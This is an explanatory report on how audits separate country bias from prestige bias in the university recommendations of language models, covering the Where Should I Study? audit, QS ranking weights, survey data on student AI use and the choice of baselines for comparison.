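# Country and prestige bias in the university advice of language models, and how audits tell the two apart

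## The problem: reputation, quality and country come together

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now advise many students on where to study. Suppose a student in Nigeria asks one for three master's programmes in public health, and the answer is Johns Hopkins, Harvard and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine. All three are real, well-regarded universities, two of them American and one British. Lists like this are common. In *Where Should I Study?* (2025), a test of three open-source models, 52 to 80 per cent of recommendations went to universities in the United States and the United Kingdom.

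The model may favour famous universities, it may favour those two countries, or the programmes it recommends may be better. The list alone cannot show which, because so many famous universities are in the same few countries. Anyone who wants to improve the advice needs to know the cause. If the model favours famous names, little-known universities lose out in England as well as Kenya, and asking for more countries would only replace Harvard with famous universities in Tokyo or Zurich. If it favours certain countries, a strong Malaysian university loses to a weaker American one. If it is reporting quality correctly, there may be little to fix.

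Researchers approach the question with audits. An audit is a test that feeds a model controlled inputs and measures how its outputs change.

### How many students ask

The best official figures come from UCAS, the charity that runs the UK's shared undergraduate admissions service. UCAS's *The Role of AI in Student Decision Making* (2026) reports a survey of more than 4,000 applicants, future applicants and first-year students in November 2025. Of those who used AI, 48 per cent had used it to explore higher education. That is a little over 40 per cent of everyone surveyed, since about one respondent in nine did not use AI. The question covered courses and university life as well as where to study. But requests to recommend universities and courses were the second most common topic, after information about subjects and courses, and one respondent gave as a typical question, "Based on everything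 you know about me, where should I apply for university?"

These students mostly use chatbots early and cautiously. Richards, UCAS's senior insight lead, writes in *Three ways prospective students are using AI when applying to higher education* that 61 per cent of those exploring with AI had compared universities, but that 43 per cent went first to university websites and only 13 per cent to chatbots. Just 8 per cent would drop a university from their shortlist because of a negative response from AI. This offers some reassurance about final choices, but less about the universities a student never hears of, since a skewed list would mainly affect students by leaving universities out.

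The main figure for the United States comes from EAB, a consulting firm that works with colleges on enrolment. Its *Nearly Half of High School Students Now Use AI in College Search* (2026) reports that 46 per cent of more than 5,000 high-school students used AI in their college search, up from 26 per cent in spring 2025. *Teens Are Using AI to Research Colleges. Is That a Good Thing?* (Prothero, 2026) reports from the same survey that nearly half of students had discovered a school that was new to them, and that scepticism was the most common attitude towards AI, at 37 per cent.

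Most of these students will choose a university within one country. The figures for students choosing between countries come largely from companies that recruit them, and they vary widely. IDP, one of these recruiters, surveyed almost 8,000 current and prospective international students in mid-2025, most of them from Asia or Africa. Times Higher Education's *Multiple possibilities now the norm for student globetrotters* (2025) reports that 54 per cent had used generative AI to help select an institution or planned to, up from 35 per cent a year earlier. *The ChatGPT Generation*, from another recruiter, INTO, reports that only 17 per cent of newly enrolled international students had used AI for their search. Part of the gap is probably because IDP included students who only planned to use AI, while INTO asked students who had already enrolled and so had searched earlier, when fewer people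 used these tools. *How AI is influencing students' university decisions* (Seith, 2026) cites research on international schools in which AI had influenced nearly a quarter of students' university decisions.

Speakers of other languages also use chatbots for university advice. He Huifeng's *How AI is changing the way China's students select a university degree* (2026) describes millions of Chinese families turning to chatbots after the summer's entrance exam results. One parent, a ride-hailing driver in Guangzhou who could not afford a consultant, knew only about universities near home until chatbots showed him where else his son's score would be enough. Without a chatbot, a family like his may consider far fewer universities.

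### How a model produces three names

Without web search, a chatbot answers from its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the question and the answer so far, and picks one of the more likely ones. If the training text often put a university's name near phrases such as "top master's programme", that name tends to get a high probability. Developers then train the model further, partly on ratings of its answers, which may also reward names that raters recognise. None of these steps requires looking up how many students finish the degree.

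A model picks universities partly at random, so the same question can produce different lists, and an auditor has to ask it many times. Asking for only three names also exaggerates small differences in likelihood. A model may be able to describe the University of Cape Town accurately and in detail, but if that university is usually its tenth most likely choice, it will hardly ever appear in a list of three.

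When web search is on, the model writes one or more search queries, a search engine returns pages, and the software adds text from them to the model's input. The model then composes its answer from that text and what it learned in training. The list therefore also depends on which pages the search engine ranks first, and these may well be league tables or universities' own marketing. Times Higher Education's *AI visibility key as students turn to ChatGPT for college searches* (2026) reports that institutional leaders are looking for ways to get their colleges into chatbots' answers, and Richards advises universities to publish clear summaries that AI tools can easily find and extract. A skew in a list made with web search may therefore come from the pages the search returned rather than from the model.

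### What a global ranking measures

Prestige here means how highly a university is regarded. Researchers usually measure it by the university's place in a global ranking, so it helps to know what goes into one. The QS World University Rankings, from the company QS Quacquarelli Symonds, score each university on nine indicators and take a weighted average. QS gives these weights:

| Indicator | Weight |
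| --- | --- |
| Academic reputation | 30% |
| Citations per faculty member | 20% |
| Employer reputation | 15% |
| Faculty–student ratio | 10% |
| Employment outcomes | 5% |
| International faculty | 5% |
| International students | 5% |
| International research network | 5% |
| Sustainability | 5% |

The two reputation scores come from surveys of more than 151,000 academics and 100,000 employers. Universities can nominate up to 400 contacts for each survey (QS, 2026). Ross (2026), in *Unwinding reputation in the rankings*, adds that academics cannot vote for their own university and that votes from abroad count for more than votes from home. The sustainability indicator also contains a little survey data, which brings the reputational share of the overall score to just over 45 per cent.

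BlueSky Thinking's *QS World University Ranking 2027* gives the London School of Economics (LSE) 81.3 for academic reputation and 99.7 for reputation with employers. Those scores contribute 0.30 × 81.3 + 0.15 × 99.7, or about 39 points out of a possible 45. The University of Oslo, with 69.8 and 25.0, gets about 25, so reputation alone puts the two universities almost 15 points apart. Ross attributes the LSE's standing with employers to its record of placing graduates in finance and consultancy and to its position at the centre of one of the world's great jobs markets. If that is right, the measure of prestige already partly reflects location.

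Reputation also affects which universities appear in the table, because a university must be in the top 20 per cent worldwide for academic reputation and have at least 100 papers in the Scopus database over five years. A college that teaches very well but does little research will usually be missing. Rankings affect reputation in turn: Ross, who defends reputation as a measure, accepts that some of a university's reputation comes from its position in rankings.

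A quality signal is information that predicts what a student would gain from a programme, such as completion rates or graduate outcomes. None of the nine QS indicators is a completion rate. Employment outcomes comes closest to a quality signal, with 5 per cent of the weight, and the faculty–student ratio is at best an indirect sign of good teaching. Prestige may still predict outcomes, but that has to be tested rather than assumed from a high rank. Students seem to distinguish prestige from quality. In Keystone Education Group's *The State of Student Recruitment* (2026), an opt-in survey by another recruitment company, cost and graduate outcomes came top of twelve factors in choosing where to study, and rankings came second from bottom.

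### Why prestige and country are hard to pull apart

A confound is a second difference that travels with the one being studied and could explain the result. For prestige, the confound is the university's country, meaning the country where the recommended or named institution is located. In the 2027 edition of the QS table, QS (2026) counts 26 American universities in the top 100, and UKEC's *QS World University Rankings 2027 Officially Released* (2026) counts 16 British ones. Australia has about nine more, going by Study Australia's *Australia excels again in QS World University Rankings 2027* (2026), so three countries hold roughly half the places. The concentration gets stronger towards the top:

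| Part of the QS 2027 table | United States | United Kingdom | Combined share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All ranked universities (just over 1,500) | 184 | 93 | about 18% |
| Top 100 | 26 | 16 | 42% |
| Top 10 | 4 | 4 | 80% |

A recommender could use only rank and have no information about countries. If it drew names at random from the top ten, 80 per cent of its recommendations would be American or British, and nearly half of its three-name lists would contain only universities from those two countries. If it drew from the whole top 100, the share of American and British recommendations would fall to 42 per cent. The 52 to 80 per cent in *Where Should I Study?* falls within that range, so a recommender with no preference between countries could in principle have produced it.

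A preference for country alone also favours famous universities, though this effect is weaker than the reverse. A recommender that picks at random from the ranked American and British universities will name a top-100 university about 15 per cent of the time, roughly double the rate of about 7 per cent for random picks from the whole table.

The overlap also shifts over time. According to The PIE News' *QS rankings* (2026), the number of American universities in the top 100 has fallen from 32 to 26 in a decade. A model trained on many years of text may reflect an older ranking than the one an auditor uses.

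Audits should distinguish the university's country from the student's nationality, which is the citizenship or home country that the person asking states or implies. Audits often vary the student's nationality and then report on the university's country. A model that sent every student to Boston would treat all nationalities identically but still favour the United States over every other country.

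### Advising a student and judging an applicant

Much of the evidence on prestige and country comes from evaluation tasks, in which a model judges an applicant, a paper or a request that carries the name of a university or country. In an advice task, by contrast, the model names or scores universities for a student. In one evaluation task, from *Need or Reputation?* (2026), the model plays a professor who has one thing to share, such as a paywalled article or a non-public dataset, and must choose between two people who ask for it, one from the Global North and one from the Global South. These terms are commonly used to divide countries into richer and poorer groups, though lists differ on which countries belong to each.

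Evaluation tasks suit experiments because everything relevant can go into the prompt. An experimenter can change the affiliation on a manuscript, leave every other word alone, and attribute any change in the verdict to the affiliation. This is much harder with an open request for three programmes, because the model supplies the names itself and whatever it has absorbed about their quality can affect which ones it picks. Although evaluation tasks allow this control, few experiments vary country and prestige together. *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews work on both kinds of bias and finds that researchers have mostly studied them separately.

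A result from an evaluation task may not carry over to advice. A model evaluating a CV doesn't have to come up with the university's name, so it can be fair to a Ghanaian university listed there and still never suggest it to a student. (Advice tasks that ask for scores on a fixed list of universities avoid this difficulty.) A famous name also means something different in each task. On an application it may be evidence about the applicant, who got through a selective admissions process, but in a recommendation it stands in for what the programme would do for someone who has not yet attended it, and the university's selectivity is poor evidence of that.

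Training may matter too. The same review cites large hiring audits in which models trained for alignment (to behave as their developers intend) discriminated less by name. Developers have obvious reasons to stop a model from marking down a job applicant for a foreign-sounding name. It is less clear that they have trained models not to favour Harvard when recommending universities. A model could therefore seem even-handed when evaluating people but still give biased advice. The opposite is also possible, because a student's budget or home country might shift the advice towards universities that the model would mark down in an evaluation.

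### The three explanations an audit has to separate

The reputation premium is the increase in a university's chances of being recommended that comes from a more famous name, when its country and the evidence of its quality stay the same. An auditor can look for it by comparing two universities in one country, but the more famous one may also be better, so the auditor has to supply evidence of quality or match the pair on it. A premium is not always an error. One applicant in the UCAS survey asked which universities had the best engineering programmes and what their rankings were, and an answer based on reputation roughly fits that request. The premium is harder to defend when a student has asked about cost or job prospects.

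By contrast, a model with a country preference should favour a British university over a Malaysian one even when the two have equal standing and equal evidence behind them. Such pairs are hard to find. Equal rank is only a rough match, because reputation makes up nearly half the score behind the rank, and because costs, visas and the language of teaching differ between countries. A student may have good reasons to care about all of these.

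The third possibility is that the model's preferences accurately reflect quality. If so, they should follow quality signals where these are available, and a preference for one university over another should disappear when the prompt shows that their results are the same. This is the hardest of the three possibilities to test, because few figures on completion and earnings are comparable across countries, and because a programme that suits one student may be a poor choice for another with less money or different plans. An auditor can't test it by using a global ranking as the measure of quality, because almost half of the ranking is based on reputation, and a model that only repeated reputations would look well informed.

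## What models recommend when students ask where to study

The figure of 52 to 80 per cent comes from the main audit of university advice, *Where Should I Study?*, by Krithi Shailya and three colleagues at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. The audit uses a genuine advice task, and its results leave little doubt that the models' lists lean towards the United States and the United Kingdom, but they don't establish why. Most of the evidence on causes comes from experiments about companies, countries and news.

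### How the audit worked

The researchers invented 360 students, one for each combination of three genders (male, female and transgender), three economic classes (high, moderate and low) and 40 nationalities. They inserted each student's details into the same request. In it, the student writes "I am a {gender} undergraduate student in my final year" and mentions "looking to apply for a Master's program". The student then adds "As a {nationality} national with a {economic_class} financial background" and asks the model to "recommend three universities with their programmes where I have a good chance of acceptance".

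The student asks which universities are likely to admit them, rather than which are best, but gives no grades or subject, so the model has almost no basis for judging their chances. The student also doesn't say whether they want to study abroad. People who mention their nationality to an adviser often want to, so a foreign university is not in itself a bad answer.

The team sent each request ten times to each of three open models: Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, Google's Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B from the French company Mistral AI. The number before the "B" is the approximate number of weights in billions. All three models were already small when the newest, Llama, came out in July 2024. They answered without web search.

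The paper gives the number of queries as 10,800 in one place, 21,600 in another and 32,400 in a third. Running 360 students through three models ten times gives 10,800 queries, so the three totals probably cover one, two and three versions of the request. One extra version asked for universities within reach of home, and the other described the student's academic record. The list of nationalities also has 39 entries instead of 40, and Llama's recommendations cover 58 countries in the abstract but 61 in a table. These discrepancies don't undermine the main finding, but they are a reason not to rely on small differences between groups.

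### Which universities came up

For the basic request, the three models produced lists of very different breadth:

| Model | Recommendations counted | Different universities | Countries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-7B | 6,900 | 96 | 22 |
| Mistral-7B | 10,994 | 229 | 27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13,176 | 481 | 58 or 61 |

Three universities in each of 3,600 answers should give 10,800 recommendations per model. Gemma gave far fewer and Llama gave more, but the paper does not explain why. This slightly affects the comparison, because a model that makes more recommendations will usually name more different universities. But Llama made about twice as many recommendations as Gemma and named five times as many different universities, so most of the gap in variety probably does not come from the difference in totals.

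A long list of names can go along with a strong lean. *Where Should I Study?* also reports, for a few countries, what share of the universities in its reference list each model named at least once. That list holds 1,503 universities from the 2024 QS table, so the shares convert into counts:

| University's country | In the reference list | Gemma | Llama | Mistral |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
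| United States | 197 | 21 | 47 | 85 |
| United Kingdom | 90 | 22 | 74 | 48 |
| Canada | 30 | 7 | 21 | 17 |
| South Africa | 11 | 4 | 11 | 6 |
| India | 46 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Nigeria | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

India stands out because Gemma and Mistral never named an Indian university, either to Indian students or to anyone else. Each nationality has nine profiles, so each model answered 90 basic requests from Indian students and could name up to 270 universities in reply. Fame could still explain the absence, because a recommender that chose only from the very top of the ranking might also leave out Indian universities.

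The table also shows that the models do not share a single "Western" bias. Llama named most of the ranked British universities but only a quarter of the American ones, while Mistral named a much larger share of the American ones. All three models received the same requests, and the world ranking was the same for all of them, so their lists would have been more similar if they had simply recommended the most prestigious universities.

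The student's gender mostly affected which subject the models recommended. They steered men towards engineering and computer science, women towards social sciences and development studies, and transgender students towards gender studies and social work. The average standing of the recommended universities differed between genders by less than 10 per cent in every model.

### When the prompt gives only a nationality

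In a smaller experiment the researchers left out gender and class and stated only the student's nationality. They report the university that each model named most often for six nationalities:

| Student's nationality | Gemma-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American | Chicago | Edinburgh | UC Berkeley |
| British | Oxford | Edinburgh | Imperial College London |
| Chinese | Oxford | Edinburgh | MIT |
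| Nigerian | Oxford | Edinburgh | Manchester |
| Indian | Oxford | Edinburgh | Illinois Urbana-Champaign |
| Cuban | Oxford | Edinburgh | UC Berkeley |

Llama's results resemble those of the hypothetical model that recommended Boston to every student, except that Llama's first choice for all six nationalities, including Americans, was a British university.

A table of the most common answers doesn't show how often the model gave each one. Edinburgh could make up 90 per cent of Llama's recommendations to Nigerians or only 12 per cent, and the table would look the same. Mistral's column may also exaggerate the differences between students. If Berkeley narrowly leads MIT for Cubans and narrowly trails it for Chinese students, the table lists different universities for two groups that are getting nearly the same advice.

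The university a model recommends most often may not be in the country it recommends most often. When the researchers gave Gemma only the student's economic class, its most frequent country was the United States but its most frequent university was Oxford, so an auditor who looked only at the top university would have got the top country wrong. Gemma's British recommendations must have been concentrated on fewer universities than its American ones.

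Some of Gemma's other frequent recommendations do not fit a preference for famous universities. Its third most common recommendation was the University of East London across all prompts that gave only a nationality, and Auckland University of Technology across those that gave only a gender. Both are far less famous than Oxford. Gemma may have been responding to the request for a good chance of acceptance, or it may have favoured English-speaking countries regardless of a university's standing, but two examples are too few to tell.

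### What the student's money changes

The clearest evidence that prestige can move comes from the students' economic class. To measure it, the researchers gave the top university in the QS table a score of 1 and let the score fall evenly to 0 at rank 1,200. Unranked universities also scored 0. These are the averages for the basic request:

| Model | High class | Moderate class | Low class | Fall from high to low |
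| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 41% |
| Gemma-7B | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 16% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 12% |

The same drop in Mistral's average could come from two quite different kinds of advice to poorer students. If every university it recommended had a rank, the average would have dropped from about 45th place to about 510th. But it would have dropped just as far if three in five of the recommendations to poorer students were still equally famous universities and the rest were unranked.

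When prompts gave only the student's class, Mistral most often recommended Stanford to high-class students, the University of California, Los Angeles to moderate-class students and the University of Texas at Austin to low-class students. All three are American, so the recommendations differed in prestige but not in country.

The researchers call the drop "digital gatekeeping" because many universities offer scholarships that could have made the better-known ones affordable. The experiment supports the claim that the class label changed the list, since the requests were otherwise identical, but it doesn't show why. A model might associate poorer students with weaker applications, which would be hard to defend, or it might favor universities that would save the student money. Few real students would call themselves "low-class", which is an odd and rather insulting phrase.

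Newer models still respond to social class, though not all of them strongly. *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, on invented American school pupils. Each model played a school counsellor and answered multiple-choice questions. The options for one question ranged from sending the pupil straight to work to recommending a good university. The task is closer to evaluation than to advice, since the model judges a pupil and names no universities.

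Adamczyk and colleagues found that when the prompt gave no other details about a pupil, the label "low-income" lowered the models' answers about college by 0.42 points on a four-point scale, compared with "a student", while "affluent" raised them by 0.47. Adding average grades and attendance to the description reduced the average shift across the four class labels and a range of school decisions from 0.31 points to 0.08. GPT-5.2 showed hardly any class effect, and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast showed the largest. The basic request in *Where Should I Study?* contains no grades, so it most resembles the prompts without details, where the gaps were largest.

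### Preferences between countries when no university is named

A model might favour Britain only because Oxford is there. One way to check is to ask about countries without mentioning universities. For *The silicon gaze*, Kerche, Zook and Graham sent 20.3 million questions to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, between March and May 2025. The model had to choose between two places each time, as in "Which country is safer, Germany or Brazil?" The 311 comparisons covered topics from bread to political stability, and the places ranged from countries to neighbourhoods.

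The researchers asked the model to choose between every pair of 197 countries. They asked about each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, because the model sometimes picked whichever country came first. That makes 197 × 196 = 38,612 questions per comparison. A country gained a point if the model chose it both times and lost a point if the model rejected it both times. If the two answers disagreed, neither country's score changed. The highest possible score was 196.

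The comparison closest to university advice was about where people are smarter. Every high-income country ranked in the top group, along with China, India and some other emerging economies. Most African countries ranked in the lowest group, with Chad last. Oxford Internet Institute's *New study finds that ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities* describes an overall systematic preference for wealthier, Western regions. However, Iran ranked first for poetry, Nigeria and Brazil did well for music, and Costa Rica had the best "vibes". The preference therefore depends on the question, and a model that favours rich countries on academic matters does not necessarily favour them in general.

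The rankings show the direction of a preference but not its size. The researchers forced a choice and set the model's randomness very low, so an option the model only slightly preferred could win nearly every time. The study also does not fully separate country from prestige. A country's reputation for clever people may come partly from its famous universities, so Oxford's prestige could raise Britain's ranking even when the question does not mention Oxford.

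Kerche, Zook and Graham propose five kinds of bias to explain their maps. Availability bias, for instance, arises because more text is accessible about rich, English-speaking places. Proxy bias means using something countable, such as Michelin stars, in place of a quality that is hard to measure. A model would show this bias if it used a university's rank as a stand-in for good teaching. The rankings are measured results, but Kerche, Zook and Graham describe their explanations as interpretive and did not test them statistically against income or other figures.

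### How often names appear in training text

The usual explanation for the bias in university lists is that models recommend the names that appear most often in their training text. Bann (2026) gives a version of this in *AI visibility is reshaping how students discover universities*, arguing that well-known universities appear in more answers because more sources mention them, and that each appearance makes the next one more likely. Bann, a search strategist at an advertising agency, presents no data for this.

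Most developers keep their training text private, which makes the idea hard to test. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by using OLMo, a family of models whose training text is public. They searched all 7.4 trillion tokens for 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products. Then they asked two OLMo models which name was more popular in every pair of the same type, and used the answers to rank the names.

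The larger model's popularity ranking of organisations, a category that would include universities, closely matched how often they appeared in its training text, with a correlation of 0.78, where 1 would mean the same order. Wikipedia page views, an outside measure of public interest, had a slightly lower correlation of 0.73 with that frequency.

That figure is high partly because, for each type, the researchers took the 200 rarest and the 200 most frequent names from their sample, and it is easy to rank a household name above an obscure one. Among the 200 most frequent organisations, the correlation was 0.43. This is probably a better guide to choices between well-known universities such as Edinburgh and Manchester, and it means other influences could also matter a lot. The researchers also asked what was popular, not what to recommend, and they did not change the training text to see whether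 the answers changed.

Some evidence suggests that the familiarity of names explains only part of the bias. In *Global is Good, Local is Bad?*, Kamruzzaman, Nguyen and Kim (2024) had models complete sentences about products, for example by choosing whether a pair of shoes was fashionable, unfashionable or just alright. The models tended to describe global brands more favourably. When the researchers replaced the brand names with "global brand" or "local brand", the association in GPT-4o rose from 0.14 to 0.39, on a scale where 0 means no association. Because these prompts contained no brand names, rare names cannot explain the bias they produced. If the same is true of universities, a model could rate "a Malaysian university" lower even when the prompt doesn't name one.

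Yet the same models often recommended local brands. When a shopper stated a home country and both options cost the same, GPT-4o suggested the local brand 75 per cent of the time, and Mistral-7B did so about as often, but Gemma-7B chose the global brand 77 per cent of the time. A model's descriptions are evidently a poor guide to its recommendations, which is a good reason to test university advice directly.

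Evidence that language models favour popular things is mixed. *Invisible to the Machine* (2026), a commercially funded audit of restaurant, café and bar recommendations, found popularity effects when models named venues freely. But it also cites a study in which a language model favoured popular items less than an older type of recommender did, one based on the choices of similar users.

### What web search adds

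A suitable web page can bring a little-known university into the answer, but only if the system finds and uses that page.

News offers a partial test. In *Web search in Latin America*, Kerche, Hafner and colleagues (2026) asked three search engines and four language models with web search (GPT, Claude, Perplexity and Grok) about 1,901 events in nine Latin American countries. The events were too recent to be in the models' training text, so the models had to rely on what they found. The models drew on a less varied set of news sources than the search engines did. For people searching in their own country and language, 41.3 per cent of the news from search engines was local, and the models' share was 3.6 to 11.6 percentage points lower. Results for other kinds of user were mixed.

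*How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026), however, found that Gemini and AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of Google's results, were less likely than ordinary Google search to use popular websites. This may not help lesser-known universities, because a less popular website can still rank Harvard first. The tools were also less likely to cite government and educational institutions. If that holds for questions about degrees, they may cite universities' own pages less often than ordinary search does. Bann reports that UCAS, Prospects and FindAMasters, three British sites that list courses, appear regularly in AI answers about universities, but again gives no figures.

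None of these studies tested advice on where to study, so we don't yet know whether web search widens or narrows the range of universities that models recommend. A direct test would send the same requests to one model with search on and then off, and compare the countries and ranks of the universities it names.

### What post-training changes

There is little evidence on how post-training, the later stage of training that draws partly on people's ratings, affects preferences between countries. Kerche, Zook and Graham found that GPT-4o-mini declared a tie or refused to answer most often on insulting comparisons, such as which country's people are uglier or more stupid, and least often on topics such as safety and political stability. They strongly suspect that human feedback taught the model to avoid the insults, but they could not check this. If they are right, post-training may suppress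 open contempt for a country but leave less obvious preferences in place, including any that affect university advice.

Post-training could also add its own bias. *Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* (2025) cites earlier research arguing that post-training often follows North American norms and so pushes answers towards American views. That might favour American universities, though it would not obviously explain why Llama tends to recommend Edinburgh. Mozafari and colleagues found the link between frequency and popularity in OLMo models that had already been post-trained, so that link, at least, persists after post-training.

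Meta, Google and Mistral AI have released versions of these models from before post-training. These versions do not reliably follow instructions, but they will continue a sentence that begins "Three good universities for a Nigerian student are". Comparing their lists with those of the post-trained models would show directly what post-training contributed, but none of the studies described here made that comparison.

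### Larger and newer models

A limited search in December 2026 found no audit of the countries in university lists from current large models, models with web search or models developed in China, though one may exist. For now, the main evidence on open requests comes from three models that few students would use today, and *Where Should I Study?* warns that its results may not extend to larger ones. In the OLMo experiment, the larger model's popularity rankings followed the training text more closely than the smaller one's, so size alone may not remove the lean. However, a larger model will usually contain more information about little-known universities and may follow the student's request more closely.

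The closest thing to a newer audit is the University of St Andrews' check on its own visibility, which put more than 3,000 questions about British universities to ChatGPT-5 in November 2025. *How visible is St Andrews in AI conversations?* (Mullen, 2025) reports that the university came third for business and sixth for computer science but did not appear for data science or music. It did well on student wellbeing and overall experience, and poorly on prestige. ChatGPT-5 therefore does not seem to apply one fixed order of prestige to every question. The check cannot show a preference between countries because every question was about the United Kingdom.

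Two other studies address related questions. *Assessing Agentic Large Language Models in Multilingual National Bias* (2025) had models rate named universities for an applicant, mainly to see whether the ratings changed with the language of the question. Daitx and Amar (2025), in *Domain-Grounded Evaluation of LLMs in International Student Knowledge*, tested whether models answer questions about admissions, visas and scholarships correctly. They used realistic questions from ApplyBoard, the student recruitment company they work for. Because the test measures accuracy, a model could pass it and still recommend only British universities.

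The one suggestive result on Chinese-developed models is about companies rather than universities. In *Cultural Encoding in Large Language Models*, Huang, Situ and Ye (2026) put English questions about 30 brands to three Chinese and three Western models. The Chinese models mentioned the brands in 88.9 per cent of cases and the Western ones in 58.3 per cent. They attribute the gap to training text, but they did not examine any, and one of the Western models also had web search. They also work for the company whose product is their main example, so the result needs independent confirmation. It is still a reason to send the university request to Qwen or DeepSeek, whose lists might lean towards different countries.

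## Choosing what to compare a list of universities with

Before calling 52 to 80 per cent too much, an auditor has to say how much would have been right. That expected share comes from a baseline, the distribution of universities or countries against which the auditor compares a model's recommendations. The simplest way to report the comparison is a ratio:

ratio = share of recommendations ÷ share of the baseline

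A ratio of 1 means that a country gets recommendations in proportion to its share of the baseline, and a ratio of 2 means that it gets twice as many.

*Where Should I Study?* compares the models' recommendations with the 2024 QS ranking, in which 13.1 per cent of universities are American and 6.0 per cent are British. Together, these two countries have 19.1 per cent of the ranked universities but got 52 to 80 per cent of the recommendations, which is 2.7 to 4.2 times their share. All other countries have 81 per cent of the ranked universities and got 20 to 48 per cent of the recommendations, about a quarter to three-fifths of their share.

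### The same lists against other baselines

Few students want a university picked at random from 1,503, so an auditor might prefer to compare the lists with the top of the ranking. OCallaghan's *The world's top 100 universities* lists 27 American and 16 British universities in the top 100 of the same edition, or 43 per cent. Measured against that share, the ratio drops to between 1.2 and 1.9. The share is similar in a different ranking. Times Higher Education's *Browse the full results of the World University Rankings 2024* lists 56 American and 25 British universities in its top 200, or 40.5 per cent.

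Another option is to count students instead of universities. The United States had 956,923 international students in 2023 and the United Kingdom had 748,461, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Internationally mobile students enrolled in tertiary education, by selected country of destination* (2026), a table of UNESCO data. ICEF Monitor's *UNESCO confirms growing trend of intra-regional student mobility* (2026) puts the world total at 7.3 million, which gives the two countries about 23 per cent. That total is rather uncertain. The country figures in the UNESCO table, which has none for Turkey, add up to only 6.5 million, and this would make the share 26 per cent. The OECD's *How do student profiles, study choices and mobility trends shape tertiary education?* counts 5.02 million, which would make it 34 per cent, but covers only OECD member countries,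 most of them rich.

However, ICEF Monitor reports that just under 3 per cent of higher education students study abroad. If a model had recommended only universities in each invented student's home country, only the American and British students in the audit would have received American or British recommendations. They make up two of the 40 nationalities, or 5 per cent of the students.

| Baseline | US and UK share | Ratio if 52% of recommendations | Ratio if 80% of recommendations |
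| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every student stays at home | 5% | 10.4 | 16.0 |
| All universities in QS 2024 | 19% | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| International students worldwide | 23% | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| International students in OECD countries | 34% | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Times Higher Education top 200 | 40.5% | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| QS top 100 | 43% | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| QS top 50 | 48% | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| QS top 20 | 70% | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| QS top 10 | 80% | 0.65 | 1.0 |

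The recommendations are the same in every row, but depending on the baseline, the models name American and British universities anywhere from 16 times as often as expected to somewhat less often than expected. An auditor who reports one ratio without explaining the choice of baseline therefore tells the reader very little.

The ratios also have different maximum values. A model that recommended only American and British universities would have a ratio of 5.2 (100 ÷ 19.1) against the whole ranking, but only 1.25 against the top ten. A ratio of 1.2 is therefore small when the comparison is the whole ranking and nearly the maximum when it is the top ten.

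Adding the American and British shares together can hide a lean towards one country. If a model gave 26 per cent of its recommendations to each, their combined share would be 2.7 times their share of the whole ranking, but the ratio would be 2.0 for the United States and 4.3 for Britain. Edinburgh was Llama's most common answer for every nationality in the smaller experiment, so the difference between the two countries' ratios could be large in practice.

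### What each comparison can show

Comparing a list with the whole ranking tests whether the model draws evenly from all ranked universities. It almost certainly doesn't, and nobody would want it to. A high ratio confirms that the list is uneven, but a preference for famous universities could explain all of the unevenness.

This baseline also depends on which universities QS ranks. QS (2023) counted 85 new entrants in the 2024 edition, more than half of them Asian. Nigeria appeared for the first time, with two universities, so a baseline built from the previous year's edition would have included no Nigerian universities.

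Comparing the list with the top of the ranking comes closer to testing whether prestige alone could explain the lean, but the result depends on the cut-off. The models seem to favour the two countries when the comparison is with the top 100, but not when it is with the top ten. The cut-off should depend on which universities the models recommend, and the audit's prestige scores give some indication of that. On its scale, which runs from 1 for the top university to 0 at rank 1,200, random picks from the top 100 would average 0.96. Mistral's recommendations to high-class students also average 0.96. But the overall averages are 0.85 for Llama, 0.74 for Mistral and 0.59 for Gemma, so most of the lists must include many universities from well outside the top 100.

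A list's average isn't enough to determine the right baseline, because very different lists can have the same average. A recommender that took half its names from the top ten and half at random from the whole table would average 0.70, close to Mistral's figure, and about 50 per cent of its recommendations would be American or British. A recommender that picked only universities ranked around 360th would have the same average, but its expected share of American and British universities could be quite different.

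A better baseline would match each recommendation by rank. For every university the model names, the auditor would take the universities ranked within, say, 25 places of it and record what share are American or British. The average of these shares is what to expect from a recommender that picks the same ranks but ignores countries. If the model's actual share were far higher, prestige as QS measures it could not fully explain the difference. The paper doesn't report such a comparison, but its prompts are public, so someone else could regenerate the lists and do the comparison. Unranked universities would need separate treatment, since they have no neighbours in the table.

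Comparing the list with student numbers shows whether the advice follows the paths that students already take. The worldwide figure of 23 per cent is only a rough guide, because the audit gave every nationality the same number of profiles, whereas nearly half of international students come from Asia. Destinations also vary widely by origin. ICEF Monitor reports that 43 per cent of mobile students from Latin America and the Caribbean stayed within the region in 2022, and nine of the audit's nationalities are from that region. The OECD finds that African students make up 52 per cent of mobile students in France and 86 per cent in South Africa. A proper baseline would use Peruvian students' destinations for the Peruvian profiles, Ghanaian students' destinations for the Ghanaian profiles, and so on, and then average them. It would also count only master's students, since the audit asked about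 master's programmes.

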